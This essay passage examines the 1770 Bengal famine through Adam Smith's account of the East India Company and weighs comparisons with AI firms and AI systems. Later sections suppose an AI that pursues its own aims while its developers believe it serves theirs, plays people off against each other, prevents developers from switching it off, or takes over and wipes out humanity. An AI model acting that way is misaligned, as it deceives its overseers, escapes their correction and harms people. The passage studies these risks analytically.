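| Price of European goods in Bengal | Low | High |
| Price of Bengal's goods in Bengal | High | Low |
| Competing traders | As many as possible | As few as possible |
| Bengal's output | As large as possible | Only what the Company can sell at a good profit |

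The Company was both ruler and merchant, and Smith thought it would nearly always act as the merchant out of habit. It treated government as a means of buying more cheaply, so it gave up a large, permanent revenue for "the little and transitory profit of the monopolist".

Smith thought the Company's servants were worse rulers than its directors. The country belonged to the directors, so they had some regard for it and harmed it mainly through ignorance. The servants wanted to make a fortune and go home. Smith wrote that once they had left with it, they would not care if an earthquake swallowed the whole country. Better information might improve the directors' conduct, but it would not change what the servants wanted.

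The servants' private trade could also do more damage than the Company's own, because the Company bought goods for Europe while its servants could deal in anything, including food. Smith had heard of chiefs of trading posts who made peasants plough up poppies and sow rice, supposedly to prevent a scarcity but really to raise the price of opium the chiefs already held. When they expected more profit from opium, they made peasants plough up grain and plant poppies instead.

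Smith thought it was useless to forbid this trade from London. He expected clerks on modest salaries, thousands of miles away, to carry on in secret and use the courts to ruin their competitors. He blamed the system of government and said that the servants' loudest critics would probably have behaved no better in their place.

In a passage Adam Smith added in 1784, *The Wealth of Nations* also discusses the shareholders. Most understood little of the business and simply took their dividends. Others bought stock for the vote, which gave them influence over who got jobs in India. A shareholder who had found posts for a few friends might care little about the dividend or even the share price, and would care still less about Bengal. Smith concluded that no other rulers had ever been "so perfectly indifferent about the happiness or misery of their subjects".

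This theory explains the Company's indifference better than it explains the tax. The best-documented harm in 1770 came from collecting the land revenue, and on Smith's reasoning a ruler who lived on that revenue should have protected the cultivators. His figures suggest one reason the Company did not. Under an agreement of 1769, it could raise its dividend in steps to 12.5 per cent, or £400,000 a year, and it owed the British government another £400,000 a year. At their height the two payments would have taken about 60 per cent of what Bengal's land yielded in the drought year. Both payments fell due every year, while the losses from ruining a village came later.

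These payments gave the directors a strong reason to want the money soon, but they did not force the Company to collect the full tax, because it also had customs revenue and trading profits.

### Who uses the case now

Kenney Jacob's *The 1770 Bengal Famine* makes an argument much like Smith's, but in engineering terms. Jacob writes that the Company kept collecting because nobody had built in a stronger instruction to stop and feed people first, and calls this a failure of "design, not villainy". The essay does not discuss AI, but applies the lesson to any profit-making body that controls something people cannot live without, such as water, housing or medicine.

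William Dalrymple's 2026 essay, republished by DT Next, does discuss AI, but it gives the famine only one sentence, as part of the Company's financial collapse. The essay is mainly about how a company can grow powerful enough to sway its own government. Dalrymple points out that the biggest technology firms spent $36 million lobbying the US government in the first half of 2025 and employ about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress.

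Other writers draw on the Company's rise to power. In a 2025 essay, reprinted in part in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, political scientist Allison Stanger argues that the Company's commercial success kept justifying new powers, until a firm chartered to trade was collecting taxes. She sees AI companies taking over public functions in the same way, with each gain in efficiency used as the excuse for the next transfer of authority. Modern Diplomacy's *The New East India Companies* (2026) compares the Company's territory with control over data and computing power. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) likens Facebook to one of the Company's fortified towns.

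The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a different comparison in a remark transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*. He worries that AI systems could play people off against each other, as the Company did with the provinces of India. The conspiracy before Plassey is a good example of this tactic.

These writers use two analogies. Dalrymple and Stanger compare the Company with an AI firm, which also has shareholders, staff and a government above it. Patel compares it with an AI system, which people build for their own purposes but which might pursue purposes of its own.

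The famine adds little to the comparison with AI firms. Dalrymple accepts that technology companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. They also do not tax farmers or control a region's harvest, and most of their customers can leave more easily than a peasant in Purnea could abandon a field. The Company's lobbying and near-bankruptcy are closer to what might happen with an AI firm.

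The famine matters more to the comparison with an AI system because it seems to show what happens when something powerful pursues a numerical target and ignores the people it affects. The comparison depends on which part of the Company represents the AI system. The simplest choice is the whole Company, with revenue as its goal. Another is to treat the directors as the developers and their employees in Bengal as the AI system they tried to control.

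### Did the Company pursue a single goal?

The servants whom Becher and Reza Khan accused of cornering grain were working for themselves. If they really made peasants sell their seed, they reduced the next harvest and with it the Company's next tax receipts. This was disloyal to the Company, and a machine that faithfully pursued revenue would not have done it.

One can reply that disloyal servants are also a useful comparison. They resemble an AI system that follows its own aims while its developers believe it is following theirs, which is another failure researchers worry about. A family that lost its seed grain was harmed just as much whether the profit went to a clerk or to the shareholders.

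But the reply changes the analogy. A system that faithfully pursues a bad goal needs a better goal, while one that disobeys needs better supervision or different motives. Jacob's remedy, an instruction to stop and feed people first, would help with a bad goal. Smith's account of the private trade suggests it would do little about disobedience, because the servants were already ignoring instructions from London.

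The land tax better supports the idea of a faithful optimizer, because the Council collected it for the Company and reported the results to London.

### Did it pursue revenue well?

A ruler who wanted revenue should have tried to keep its peasants alive, because they could not pay tax if they died. Jacob accepts that mass death was bad for the Company's business and says that its revenues fell sharply in the years afterwards. Revenues had not fallen by 1771–72, however. Hastings thought that force had kept them up, and landlords later ran short of tenants.

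A rough calculation suggests that tax relief might have cost the Company little, which makes it hard to argue that demanding the full tax was obviously good business. Cancelling half of what the Company collected in Bengal in 1770–71 would have cost it Rs 7 million. At 5 per cent interest, that sum is worth the same as Rs 350,000 a year for ever, or 2.5 per cent of annual collections. The relief would therefore have paid for itself if it had prevented a permanent loss of more than 2.5 per cent of the revenue. Even the lowest estimate of the deaths, Datta's, is 4 to 5 per cent of the population. But nobody knows how many of those people tax relief would have saved, and populations recover, so the real benefit to the Company could have been smaller.

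The Company had a selfish reason to keep people alive, and the usual explanation for its failure to do so is that it was optimising over a short horizon. The yearly payments and the servants' plans to leave are decent evidence for this, independent of the famine itself. The najai made the problem worse. It required survivors to pay their dead neighbours' tax, so for the first year or two the deaths barely showed in the Company's revenue.

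A short horizon does not fully explain the Company's conduct. Smith reported that the Company's debts grew between 1769 and 1773 despite its new territorial income, partly because it had accepted more than £1.2 million of bills drawn on it from India. He thought the extra revenue had mainly given the Company's servants an excuse to spend and steal more. The Company was much better at collecting money than at keeping it, so "optimizer" describes its tax collection more accurately than its business as a whole.

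### Officials who objected

The Company was not completely indifferent to the people it ruled. Becher tried to restrain the grain buyers. The Council paid for some free food and admitted to London that it could not justly insist on full payment.

Jacob answers that some officials were appalled but the system still collected revenue. The evidence mostly supports this. The officials who saw the famine could report it and hand out some rice, but they could not cancel the tax without the Council's approval. The Council had more freedom but used little of it. The Company spent a tiny amount on relief compared with its land revenue, so it is fairer to say that it gave its subjects very little weight than none.

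This difference could make an AI system either more dangerous than the Company or less. The Company employed people who walked past the dying in Patna and Murshidabad, and some of them tried to help although nothing in their job rewarded it. An AI system would have no such sympathy unless its training produced it. But its developers can at least try to train it to care about people, whereas the Company's directors could change their servants' orders and pay but not their characters.

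### Parliament's power to intervene

The British state was stronger than the Company. It could change the Company's constitution, and it eventually took away the Company's territory. People might have no such power over a very capable AI system. If they did, the famine would be a warning about acting too late, not about losing control for good.

In 1770, though, London's power to intervene was useless to the starving. The Council's warning of 23 November 1769 would have reached London in late May 1770, and a reply sent the same day would have arrived in late November, the month the Council declared the famine over.

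Parliament's later reforms did not satisfy Smith either. In 1773 Parliament doubled the stock a shareholder needed to vote, from £500 to £1,000, and lengthened directors' terms from one year to four. Smith thought no such change could make the shareholders fit to govern, because most of them would still have too little interest in Bengal to pay attention to it. The House of Commons also resolved that, once the Company had paid down its debts, three quarters of its surplus should go to the state. Smith expected this to make the shareholders even more careless, since most of any money they saved would go to somebody else. By 1784 the Company was asking for help again.

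In 1788 Parliament put Hastings on trial, but he had taken charge at Calcutta only in 1772, so the trial did not deal with the men who had governed during the famine. The prosecution failed after seven years. The Crown took over the Company's possessions in 1858, after a huge uprising against the Company's rule and 85 years after the first reforms.

Parliament was also a poor judge of the Company, since the government and many members profited from Bengal. A strong overseer may want something other than to restrain the company it oversees. Dalrymple contrasts Parliament's attempt to limit the Company's violence with the US government's treatment of Anthropic, an AI company. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

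Stanger argues that speed is now the main difficulty, because a company can change its software overnight while a congressional investigation takes months or years. An AI system could do harm faster than the Company did in 1770, but its developers could also learn of the harm and switch the system off within minutes, unless it had found a way to stop them.

### A ruler that needed its subjects

The Company depended on the people of Bengal to grow the crops, weave the cloth and pay the tax, but an advanced AI system with robots to do its work might not depend on anyone. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, writes that he expects AI to take over and wipe out humanity by default, because it "can better pursue its goals without us". The Company let so many of its subjects die even though it needed them that a ruler with no such need might do worse.

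Smith's example of the Dutch East India Company is closer to this situation than Bengal is. The Dutch wanted only as much spice as they could sell at a high price, so they needed few workers. They were said to burn the surplus and pay people to strip the wild clove and nutmeg trees. According to Smith, they used various kinds of oppression to reduce the population of several Molucca islands to little more than the number needed to supply their garrisons and visiting ships with food. He thought the English company's policy in Bengal tended the same way but had not had time to go as far.

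The Company's dependence on its subjects also harmed them. It taxed the survivors of the famine heavily because it wanted their money, and the najai made each survivor a more valuable source of tax without making them any safer. An AI system that had nothing to gain from people would have no reason to tax them, but it could still harm them by taking the land, water or energy they live on, which is a different danger from the one Bengal's cultivators faced.

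The argument also assumes that the AI system would be indifferent. Smith could point to causes of the Company's indifference, such as servants who meant to go home and shareholders who bought stock to find jobs for their friends. An AI system would have neither, so any reason to expect indifference from it would have to come from how its developers train it and how it behaves.
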